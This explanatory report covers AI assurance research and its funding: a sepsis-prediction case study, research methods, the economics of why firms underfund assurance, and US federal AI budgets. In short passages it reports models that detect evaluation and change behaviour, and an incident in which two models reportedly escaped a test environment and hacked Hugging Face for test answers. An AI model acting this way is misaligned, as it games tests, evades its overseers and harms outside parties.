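# Public funding for AI assurance research and the research priorities of AI companies

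## What is AI assurance, and who pays for research on it?

AI assurance is the work of producing and judging evidence that an AI system behaves as claimed and that its risks are acceptable for a given use. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy and later spread to fields such as cybersecurity and quality management. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system performs, evaluating its risks, and communicating the result to the people deciding whether to rely on it. Governments, AI companies and philanthropies all pay for research into how to do this well, but they have different reasons for doing so and therefore tend to fund different research.

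Hospitals have to decide whether to rely on AI models that predict sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection. Sepsis is a leading cause of death among US inpatients, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, the leading supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, offers a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a patient who will develop sepsis above one who will not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Another hospital has to judge whether these results justify trusting the model. Many hospitals face similar decisions. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive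 AI at US hospitals*, estimated that 70% used AI in 2025 to predict risks for inpatients.

### From a claim to an assurance case

Epic's figure describes three other sites, but the hospital needs to know about its own wards. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Defense Department and the non-profit MITRE, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. The definition also requires that the system be operating within its defined scope and that the confidence last throughout the system's life. So the hospital has to define the scope first.

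The usual tool for this is an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe or reliable enough for a stated use. It has one top claim, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for those claims. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the top claim should identify the system's version, tasks, operating conditions and criteria for acceptable risk, and the finished case should state which changes would require a new check. The hospital's top claim might read, "Version 2 of the model, tuned on our records, catches at least 60% of sepsis cases among our adult patients early enough to act, without more false alarms than our nurses can handle."

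Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, provide some of the evidence needed for such a claim. They followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model on their own past records. At each system, they set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Part of the claim | Evidence that would support it | What Wong and colleagues found |
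|---|---|---|
| The model ranks patients correctly | Scores compared with later diagnoses | AUROC from 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site |
| Staff can cope with the alerts | Share of flagged visits with real sepsis | 13% to 26% |
| The warning comes in time | Hours between alert and onset | Median from 1.9 to 10.3 hours |
| It works for different groups | Accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity | No major gaps beyond those that track sepsis rates |
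| Patients do better | Outcomes with and without the model | Outside the study's design |
| Accuracy lasts | Repeated measurement in use | One overall figure per site, from the first 2 to 17 months |

Epic's figure holds up reasonably well, since it falls inside the range the outside researchers found. But none of the four could have used it to choose an alert threshold. Catching 60% of cases took a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a patient with a score of 25 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. The analysis also left out about 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because the patients fell ill within an hour of arrival, before they had the blood count that the model needs to score new arrivals reliably. Wong and colleagues conclude that each hospital should run its own test. Many do not. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports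 that 61% of US hospitals with predictive models check accuracy locally and 44% check for bias.

Accuracy also doesn't settle whether an AI system is safe. *From model failure to system harm* points out that a clinician may catch a false alarm before it does any harm, or the alarm may lead to a biopsy, and that even a correct recommendation can do harm if it overwhelms the people who have to act on it. Researchers have already published a template assurance case for AI in clinical diagnosis, but *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that such approaches cover the model better than they cover the doctor using it.

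The practice is much older than modern AI. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case, the best-known kind of assurance case, in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces how frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have since adopted it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies. The paper criticises the AI versions by comparing them with those in aerospace. Aerospace engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, with testing as one step among many. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because nobody found dangerous behaviour when they tested it. The criticism is fair, though part of the problem is that nobody yet knows how to design a large model in a way that would support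 the stronger, design-based argument.

### What assurance is not

AI safety is the wider effort to stop AI systems from causing harm. A company that retrains its sepsis model to miss fewer patients is doing safety work, and showing a hospital that the retrained model misses fewer is assurance. Assurance also covers whether a system is useful, which safety work need not address. Some authors use the term more narrowly. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* treats assurance as one of three parts of AI safety, mainly about whether people can understand what a system is doing.

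AI governance is the set of laws, policies, institutions and norms through which people make decisions about AI. For example, a rule that hospitals must test models on their own patients would be part of governance, while the test itself would be a form of assurance.

The sale of audits is easy to confuse with assurance research because both are called "assurance". *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market survey by the UK technology ministry (DSIT), counted 524 firms selling assurance goods and services in the UK and put their contribution to the economy at £1.01 billion. These firms sell advice, training and technical testing tools. They mostly apply methods, so a country can have a booming assurance industry with very little research behind it. Their work has not settled whether the methods are effective, which is a research question. The UK government's *Trusted third-party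 AI assurance roadmap* (2025) called the quality of these goods and services unclear and noted how few forums exist for collaborative research.

### What researchers study

Research is necessary because older ways of checking software don't work well for modern machine-learning models. Engineers can read the code of a conventional program, but Kapusta and colleagues explain that a modern machine-learning model is hard to predict, can respond very differently after small changes in its input, and usually has no formal theory that guarantees its behaviour. Five families of research aim to address these problems.

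Evaluation means testing what a model can do or how it behaves. The four-site sepsis study is an example. The open research problem is how far any test result applies to conditions outside the test. This is harder to judge for the most advanced models, because some can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behavior.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour, often from its internal workings. A hospital might care about this because a model can rely on a shortcut, as the first Epic model did. It used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection. Wong and colleagues list this among the likely reasons it performed poorly in outside tests. An analyst with access to a simple statistical model can spot such a shortcut by reading the weights, but this is far harder in a large neural network. Explanations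 of a model's mechanism also remain scarce as evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews literature in which far fewer works rely on such explanations than on tests of a model's behaviour.

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly when someone tries to make it fail. An attacker might alter a few pixels in a scan so that a model misreads it. A sepsis score that uses only a hospital's own lab results is less exposed to attack than a chatbot that reads documents from strangers.

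Formal verification means producing a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system has a stated property. A hospital could in principle obtain a proof that the software never attaches one patient's blood results to another patient's score, but not that the score predicts sepsis, because that depends on patients as well as on code.

Monitoring in use means studying whether a system still performs as well as it did when it was approved. Accuracy can fall when laboratory equipment, coding habits or patient populations change. ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, states on its *PRECISE-AI* programme page that no clinical AI models are regularly tested during use and that doctors' intuition is the main way of noticing decline. "No" is probably too strong. *From Algorithm to Bedside* says more cautiously that most deployed tools are never systematically re-evaluated, and that such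 surveillance is essential but "rarely funded". The problem gets worse when people are less involved. Where AI reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, a hospital can no longer compare radiologists' readings with one another, so *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists reread a random sample.

### Who pays, and what for

Mission agencies fund research that supports their own department's work. DARPA does this for the US military. It started AI Forge with partners in 2026, arguing that some AI problems matter for national security but "lack immediate commercial applications" (DARPA, *AI Forge*, 2026). ARPA-H does the same for health, and its PRECISE-AI programme directly addresses the hospital's missing evidence. The agency wants tools that detect when a clinical model has degraded, find the cause and correct it, with a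 separate team to verify that they work.

Science agencies such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) mainly fund research to produce knowledge, usually at universities, and do not require it to serve a particular user. A study of why models in general lose accuracy when the population they are used on changes would suit NSF, even if no hospital could use the findings for years.

Measurement bodies develop tests and standards for others to use. In the United States, this is the job of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST will grade models on exclusive data. That matters because a model may have seen the answers to a public test during training.

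Government AI security institutes are newer and concentrate on the most capable models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and does its own research, including on safety cases. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The division is tiny and, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

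Frontier developers pay for research on their own models, choose the questions, and have the best access to the models. Epic is in the same position in the hospital's case. The only source Wong and colleagues could cite for its internal accuracy figures was a video call with the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. That is nearly right, but it overlooks the government institutes.

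Philanthropies can support work that serves neither a product nor a government mission. ARI's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* describes their funding as limited in size and breadth. ARI is an advocacy group that wants Congress to fund the field, so it has a reason to stress the shortfall.

The form of payment also matters. A grant supports researchers in pursuing a question, often one they proposed themselves, and the funder accepts that the answer may be disappointing. Under a contract, the funder buys specified work to be delivered by a set date. With a prize, the funder describes a result and pays whoever achieves it, which helps when nobody can predict who that will be. Procurement is the purchase of a product or service for use. A hospital that refuses to buy a model without local test results gives the seller a reason to do research, even though the hospital doesn't pay for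 any.

The best form of funding depends largely on how mature the idea is. Basic research studies how something works, and later development turns a known method into something people can use. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) recommends small, fast NSF grants for fundamental questions. Where researchers can define clear milestones, he favours advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that does not exist yet. ARPA-H funds work somewhere in between. Its *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions* tell applicants to budget for three years, to test two clinical uses at three sites each in the first phase, and to expect the agency to reduce the number of teams before the last phase.

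### Most public AI research money goes elsewhere

Most public money for AI research pays for more capable AI and for AI as a tool in medicine, physics and other fields, rather than for assurance. In a memo, Kraprayoon proposes that US agencies move 5 to 10% of their existing AI research funds into assurance and security. The memo doesn't give the present share, but the proposal would make little sense if that share were already large.

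Using AI to do science and making AI dependable are different purposes, even when a budget lists both as "AI research". A chemist with a grant to search for new catalysts with a neural network may find one without learning more about when such networks fail. The US health department pays for both kinds of work. In June 2026, HHS (2026) invited proposals to develop and test AI tools that help clinicians make decisions from medical images. The winners will have to produce some evidence that their own tools work. The department's separate PRECISE-AI programme funds research on whether tools like these still work years after a hospital installs them.

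## Why would companies underfund some assurance research and not the rest?

The companies that sell clinical AI could pay for PRECISE-AI's research themselves. They have engineers and data, and their customers would benefit. The standard explanation of why they might not dates from around 1960, when two economists at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked whether private firms would do enough research if left alone. Both concluded that a firm judges research by what it can earn from the results, which is often much less than the results are worth to everyone.

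### Knowledge that rivals can copy

In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Richard Nelson argued that a firm will fund a project if it expects the revenue to exceed the cost, so the pursuit of profit would produce about the right amount of research if firms could collect the full value of their discoveries. They rarely can with basic research, because its results often turn out to be useful in businesses they aren't in. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur's work on chicken cholera. Pasteur accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain, and they fell ill and recovered. When he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, they stayed healthy, and he changed the subject of his research to find out why. A poultry company that had paid for the original study could not have collected most of the value of what he learned.

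*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) made the argument more general by treating research as the production of information. Information is hard to sell because buyers can't judge its value without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Any buyer can also copy it cheaply and undercut the seller. A firm that uses the information in a product reveals some of it, and employees take more with them when they change jobs. Research is also risky, and firms can't easily insure against failure because a team with insurance would have less reason to succeed.

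Patents solve only part of the problem. In Arrow's example, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge anyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance. But another inventor may read the result and start testing chemically related metals, and no workable patent law could make that inventor pay for the hint. Basic research produces mostly such hints, so Arrow expected firms to neglect it most.

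Appropriability, the share of an innovation's total benefit that the organisation paying for it can capture, tends to be low for assurance methods. If a company publishes a better way to tell whether test results will hold up in real use, its rivals can use it immediately. If the company keeps the method secret, the test will persuade few people outside the company. Trout (2025) applies this argument to frontier AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, arguing that safety research consists mostly of ideas, which spread easily, and that most of the cost comes before there is anything to sell. Trout calls the result "essentially a public good", meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to prevent anyone from using it.

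Trout doesn't apply the label to safety research that makes small improvements to established techniques. Companies have worked extensively on reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers and remains central to the companies' products. But he expects companies to underfund exploratory work, such as designs for entirely new kinds of AI system with formally verifiable guarantees.

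### A worked example

The numbers in this example are imaginary. A company that sells sepsis models is considering two assurance projects.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A general method for predicting whether a test at one hospital will hold at another, for any company's model | Fewer false alarms from the company's own model |
| Cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total benefit to everyone | $50 million | $20 million |
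| Share the company captures | 15% | 80% |
| What the company earns | $7.5 million | $16 million |
| The company's decision | Decline | Go ahead |

The company does Project B, although Project A is more valuable. A would produce $40 million more than it costs, compared with $10 million for B, but the company would lose $2.5 million on A. To break even, the company would have to capture 20% of the benefit from A.

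Suppose that three rivals could also earn $7.5 million each from Project A. Together the four companies would earn $30 million, so they could split the cost at $2.5 million each and all profit. But each would profit more if the other three paid. Nelson suggested cooperative industry laboratories as one way to address this problem. Such laboratories suit pre-competitive research, which rivals can share because it comes before products, but someone has to get the companies to join.

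A company may invest in research even if it captures only a small share of the benefit. *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts private research spending at $463 billion a year against $138 billion of public money, which suggests that firms don't refuse every project with large benefits to others. A company that captured only 2% of the benefit would still pay for a $10 million project worth more than $500 million in total. Companies can therefore do a lot of research and still do too little relative to its value, as the theory predicts.

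### Harms that fall on outsiders

Some of the benefit of assurance goes to people who never buy the product. Trout separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. A chatbot that makes up a refund policy hurts the business that bought it, which can complain or switch to another supplier. Third parties can't take their business elsewhere because they never bought the product. Economists call this kind of harm to third parties an externality.

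Trout's example of a third-party accident was a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when, according to ARI, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have had to pay for it.

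The law can correct this by making companies pay for the harm they cause. This works less well when the damage exceeds what a company owns, because the company would go bankrupt before paying in full and so has less to lose than its victims. Trout had previously treated this as the main problem in frontier AI. In 2025 he examined the companies' finances and found that the largest listed ones could probably survive a $20 billion claim, about the most that commercial insurers could cover, but several startups might not. He concluded that competition between the companies distorts their choices at least as much as their inability to pay for the largest harms.

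Liability also depends on identifying who caused the damage. Kraprayoon expects companies to neglect dangers that arise when many AI agents interact, because it may be unclear whose agent was responsible. He contrasts these dangers with car crashes and bad customer service, which companies have strong reasons to prevent on their own.

### Buyers who cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one

A company can charge extra for safety only if its customers can recognise it. According to Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, organisations that buy AI have no reliable, independent way to know whether a system will perform as promised where they plan to use it, and sellers of good systems can't credibly show that theirs are better. Resaro sells AI testing, so it has an interest in this claim, but the sepsis model is a good example of the problem. Epic's accuracy figure was roughly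 right, but a hospital could not have known that from the figure itself. If buyers can't recognise safety, a seller that spends heavily on it has higher costs than a careless competitor without attracting more customers.

Published test scores may not help buyers much. Watney (2023), in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, told Congress that AI companies tend to publicise the tests that make their models look good, or create new tests, and that this makes models hard to compare. Companies also have little reason to agree on a common test if they expect to do badly on it.

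Independent assurance ought to solve the problem, but few organisations ask for it. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, a March 2026 report from a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, attributes demand to regulation, liability and market expectations. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, summarises the report's reasons why these have not been enough:

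- Many organisations outside heavily regulated sectors such as finance don't know what could go wrong with the AI they use.
- Those that do know often haven't heard that they can hire someone to check it.
- Regulation differs from place to place, so companies wait to see what it will require.
- Developers are reluctant to show outsiders their models and documents.
- Developers already have their own testing teams.

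Wahl's employer, Armilla, insures companies against AI failures and would gain from more demand. The last two reasons are also weaker evidence of a market failure than the others, because an internal team may find a fault more cheaply than an outsider could, and companies have legitimate secrets. But an internal result does little to reassure a customer who doesn't trust the company.

Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports a poll by Partnership on AI at a workshop in Glasgow. Asked what would help, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, through registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. Low demand was among the biggest gaps for 52% of those attending. People who go to assurance workshops are likely to think more assurance is needed, so the poll is weak evidence about demand. Pratt's report from the assurance firms is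 more useful. They said that customers requested monitoring after deployment less than any other service, even though it is basic to any credible system of assurance. If customers don't ask for monitoring, a firm has little reason to pay for research into better ways of doing it.

Poor research may in turn keep demand low. Buyers have good reason to doubt audits that rely on unproven methods, but auditors need buyers' money to prove those methods. Partnership on AI expects demand to rise as the quality of independent assurance improves. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, the study behind the UK government's market figures, found that both supply and demand were below their potential. It attributed this to poor information, benefits to outsiders, uncertainty about the AI market and failures to coordinate, and it listed support for research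 among five possible remedies.

Even expert buyers with a lot at stake have trouble buying assurance. In UK defence and security, according to Imperial College London, the risk of serious errors and the need to check suppliers' claims create demand for assurance, but confusion about what is on offer, limits on sharing information and slow procurement hold it back.

### Competition that makes delay costly

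Assurance takes time as well as money. A company that delays a new model for three months to investigate a strange test result may lose customers to a rival that released on schedule. Trout argues that this pressure is especially strong in frontier AI, where more data and computing power reliably produce better models, while research on rare disasters offers no reliable commercial return. A startup that is losing money may also worry more about falling behind this year than about a possible future lawsuit.

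Trout's evidence for neglect is suggestive but indirect. He cites press reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He also cites OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% said that safety research should have higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that the neglect mostly concerns catastrophes. But the survey asked for opinions about priorities and did not measure company spending.

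ARI blames slow progress on competition and on the difficulty of the research, but difficulty is not a market failure. If nobody knows how to explain what a large neural network is doing, a government grant doesn't make the problem easier, although it may pay for more attempts.

Economists also disagree about whether competition reduces research. Arrow thought a monopolist would have less reason to invent. Suppose an invention slightly cuts the cost of making a product, from *c* to *c′*. An inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry can earn the saving, *c* − *c′*, on every unit the industry sells. A monopolist restricts sales to keep prices high, so it makes the saving on fewer units. But Arrow left copying out of this comparison, and copying is the main problem for assurance methods.

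Later work, however, suggests that competition discourages safety research with a large upfront cost, because each company has fewer sales over which to spread that cost. Trout finds the evidence mixed. One study found that more concentrated industries put more effort into controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it. In theory, companies could even spend too much on safety if their products are so similar that they use safety to take customers from one another, though this works only for safety that customers notice. Competition therefore probably changes what kind of assurance research companies do more than it reduces the total.

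### Reasons for companies to pay

Many assurance problems also make AI products harder to sell. Businesses hesitate to use AI for important work when it makes things up, and Trout says a company that solved this would gain a substantial advantage over its rivals. He has no doubt that companies spend a lot on the problem. Kraprayoon, who wants more public funding, points out that AI companies need better security to sell to large businesses and regulated industries.

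Companies also want to protect their reputations. Many assurance firms told the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, that this was the main reason customers came to them, though foreign regulation was becoming more important. But companies in one industry partly share a reputation, so a careless company can damage the careful ones. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, US nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer now requires membership. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation. But it began only after a disaster, and government regulators who could revoke licences backed it.

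Insurers are another possible source of money. US car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. They do it because they pay for crashes and have no stake in which manufacturer wins. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that could fund safety research for the whole industry. He accepts that such an insurer wouldn't pay for speculative techniques that don't apply to its customers' existing products. Partnership on AI adds that insurance mainly covers legal liability, so it would do little about harms for which nobody can sue.

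Interpretability is harder to explain with the theory. Watney told Congress in 2023 that companies naturally spend less time on understanding how models make decisions than on finding commercial uses for them. Yet the promising early result he cited came from Anthropic, which published it for anyone to use. Nobody would have predicted that work from appropriability alone. The company may have hoped to attract researchers or reassure customers, or its staff may have cared about the problem. Arrow noted the importance of motives other than money, but he had in mind universities, governments and private individuals.

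Nelson later doubted how much his argument explains. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of his original paper but thought it simplistic to treat universities only as a repair for failing markets, because the fact that companies do something badly doesn't explain why universities do it well. He also admitted he was wrong to assume that nobody could patent basic science. A patent can increase a company's share of the benefit, but it also lets the company stop others from building on the result.

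Nelson also gave up the idea that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses. Much of the work called basic research aims at deep understanding of a practical problem, and he counted computer science among the fields where this is common. Assurance research often has this aim too. A study of why a model fails may answer a fundamental question and also soon improve a product, so how basic a project sounds is a poor guide to whether a company will fund it.

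### When public money adds something

A public funder therefore needs to ask whether industry would do the work anyway. Research that happens because of public money, and would not have happened without it, is called additional. A simple test for a project is:

Expected added value = *B*(1 − *p*) − *C*

*B* is the total benefit, *C* is the cost and *p* is the chance that industry would do the work without public money. Suppose *p* is 0.05 for Project A and 0.9 for Project B.

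- Project A: $50 million × 0.95 − $10 million = $37.5 million
- Project B: $20 million × 0.10 − $10 million = −$8 million

The funder should pay for A and leave B to the company. Funding A is worthwhile as long as *p*, the chance that industry would do the work anyway, is below 80%, so A is a safe choice even if the estimate of *p* is badly wrong. Funding B is worthwhile only if *p* is below 50%.

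The formula somewhat understates the value of funding Project B because it counts the $10 million as lost even if the grant only replaces money that the company would have spent. The company could then spend its own $10 million on something else. If that other spending is worth $10 million, the added value becomes (1 − *p*)(*B* − *C*), which is $38 million for A and $1 million for B. A still ranks above B, but funding B now appears to add little value rather than cause a net loss.

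A single value of *p* also leaves out timing. Industry might be almost certain to develop a method, but not until five years after hospitals need it. The benefit of public money would then be that hospitals could use the method five years earlier.

Nobody knows *B* or *p* in advance. Arrow thought that a government could do little better than adjust its spending according to the returns on past research. Nelson came to think that even this kind of reasoning assumes too much, because researchers often fail to imagine the path their work will take, let alone give it a probability. Companies usually know their own plans better than an agency does, but a company that wants a subsidy has a reason to say it would never do the work without one.

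### Public funders have failures of their own

Even if companies underfund some research, a government may not choose better. The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, argues that war, not market failure, brought the British and US governments into research funding. In its account, Vannevar Bush, who ran US wartime research, wrote his 1945 case for peacetime funding because he feared losing the scientists he had recruited. This history doesn't refute Nelson and Arrow, since their argument could justify funding that began for another reason, but it suggests that governments fund what they themselves need. DARPA chooses problems for AI Forge that matter to national security, so a problem that matters neither to companies nor to any agency's mission may still go unfunded.

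The writer Terence Kealey goes further and argues that government support for science is wasteful and unnecessary because industry and philanthropy would provide what society needs. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Science Funding Contrarian* responds with the example of his own field, biomedicine, where private companies develop nearly all modern drugs but rely heavily on publicly funded knowledge. The example shows that public research has been useful, but not how much of it companies would have paid for themselves, which depends on whether public money displaces private spending. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of US support for computing, takes the theoretical objections to public funding seriously but concludes that, on the evidence, markets alone would spend too little on research.

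Even a well-chosen project can go wrong because of how its contract is written. Arrow discusses contracts that repay a company's costs and add a fixed fee. These let a company take on research that it would otherwise find too risky, but it earns the same fee for a poor result as for a good one. The hope of further contracts still gives it some reason to do good work. Charles Hitch, a RAND colleague who commented on Arrow's paper, described how the buying of military aircraft had changed. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the Army flew them against each other and bought the winner. By the early 1960s, development cost so much that companies competed with drawings and estimates instead. They had strong reason to be optimistic, and the Air Force tended to prefer the most optimistic proposals. It was then stuck with a single supplier. Hitch thought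 that companies might have to share more of the risk, but he admitted that economists had no practical alternative to offer.

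## How much do governments and companies spend?

The US government spends about $4 billion a year on AI research, but its official count doesn't list assurance separately. The clearest public figure is the $56 million Congress gave NIST, the federal measurement agency, for AI work in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. Frontier developers probably spend far more than that on safety research, but they disclose too little for outsiders to say how much.

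### NIST and its AI centre

The NIST figure comes from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing on the president's budget request. The administration wants to raise NIST's AI budget to $73.0 million in FY2027. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, this would increase AI staff positions from 93 to 127. The AI increase is the only programme increase in NIST's request. The agency's total budget would fall by 28%, even excluding the one-off projects that Congress added in 2026.

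Almost all of the extra AI money would go to CAISI, the NIST centre that tests advanced models. About $11 million would pay for more testing of American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models, and for "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". That second aim is at least partly political, so some of the money might do little for assurance.

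CAISI's budget would grow to $27 million according to the committee, or $28 million according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials. The higher figure seems to include all of the $17.0 million increase in NIST's AI budget, about $0.9 million of which the committee treats as a general adjustment to existing costs.

CAISI has about $11 million this year. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the instructions that came with the money, which required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million through CAISI. So the centre gets about a fifth of NIST's AI budget. Much of the rest also fits the definition of assurance, since NIST's job is to develop measurements and standards, but some of it pays for agreeing on standards rather than for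 research.

In an April 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked House appropriators to increase both amounts. Another 25 organisations signed it, including the business software company Workday and a software trade association. Economic theory would predict their support if good tests are a public good.

### Congress has not settled the 2027 budget

The president's request is only a proposal, and neither chamber of Congress has accepted its deepest cuts. It would give NSF, the main federal funder of university computer science, $4.0 billion, which is $4.8 billion less than in FY2026. The House bill would cut NSF by 20%, according to *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the Senate's draft, released on 12 November, would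 give NSF slightly more than it has now.

| | FY2026, enacted | FY2027, president's request | FY2027, House bill | FY2027, Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion | $7.0 billion | $8.8 billion |
| NIST | $1.85 billion | $0.85 billion | $1.30 billion | $1.1 billion |

The NIST totals are hard to compare because they include different amounts of one-off spending that members of Congress direct to particular projects. This spending makes up $663 million of the FY2026 total and $275 million of the House figure. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, mentions AI among the fields the money should support but gives no amount for AI or CAISI.

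CAISI's $27 million was still a request in early December 2026 because the two chambers had not yet agreed. Agencies were running on a temporary funding law due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

A separate bill would put CAISI into law and authorise funding. The House Science Committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation allows Congress to provide money later through a separate appropriation, which can be much smaller. Congress has authorised $18.9 billion for NSF in FY2027, more than twice what even the Senate draft would provide.

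Under the president's request, NSF expects to fund 7% of competitive proposals across all fields of science, down from 18%. AI would do better than most fields. The request includes $655 million for AI at NSF, according to the House Science Committee. An earlier federal count put NSF's AI research at about $890 million in FY2025. If the two figures count the same things, AI would lose about a quarter of its funding, while NSF as a whole would lose more than half.

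### Federal AI research by agency

That earlier count is the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress on federal computing research. It lists programmes mainly about AI separately from the AI share of programmes mainly about something else, such as robotics or data analysis. The table adds the two together.

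| Agency | FY2025, estimated ($ million) | FY2026, requested ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 1,265 | 748 |
| NSF | 890 | 517 |
| Energy Department, including nuclear security | 646 | 531 |
| Defense Department, except DARPA | 531 | 394 |
| DARPA | 324 | 242 |
| ARPA-H | 158 | 50 |
| Agriculture Department | 111 | 99 |
| NIST | 56 | 54 |
| Others | 211 | 188 |
| Total | 4,191 | 2,823 |

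The FY2025 column is a better guide to actual spending than the FY2026 column, which shows what the president requested in May 2025. Congress later gave some agencies much more than that. NSF's total budget, for example, fell by only about 3% from FY2025 to FY2026, so its AI research funding probably did not shrink by the 42% the table implies.

NIST accounts for about 1.3% of the FY2025 total. NIH, which supports medical research, is the largest funder. More than three-quarters of its AI money comes from programmes whose main subject is not AI, including over $500 million from data management and analysis. Much of this money probably pays for using AI rather than assuring it.

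The report describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments". This is close to the economic case for public funding, but the budget tables don't show how far agencies' spending complements that of industry. Two of the six AI focus areas are close to assurance. One covers the security and resilience of AI systems, including interpretability and defences against attack, and the other covers standards, benchmarks and evaluation. The National Science and Technology Council gives no dollar amount for either. Assurance research also appears outside the AI category, such as work on "assured autonomy" under computer systems that control physical equipment.

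Kraprayoon's proposal to move 5 to 10% of federal AI research money into assurance and security would mean about $210 million to $420 million a year at FY2025 levels, roughly four to seven times NIST's entire AI budget. Federal spending on assurance is now probably between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, but this is a guess. The lower end assumes that most of NIST's AI work counts and little else does. The upper end allows for projects at DARPA, NSF and the health agencies that the tables don't list separately.

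### The Genesis Mission

The government has committed much more to using AI for science. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, aims to double the productivity of American research and speed up its impact within a decade. The Energy Department is building a platform that connects its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data with AI systems. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion to the effort (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). On the same day the president's science adviser told Congress that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

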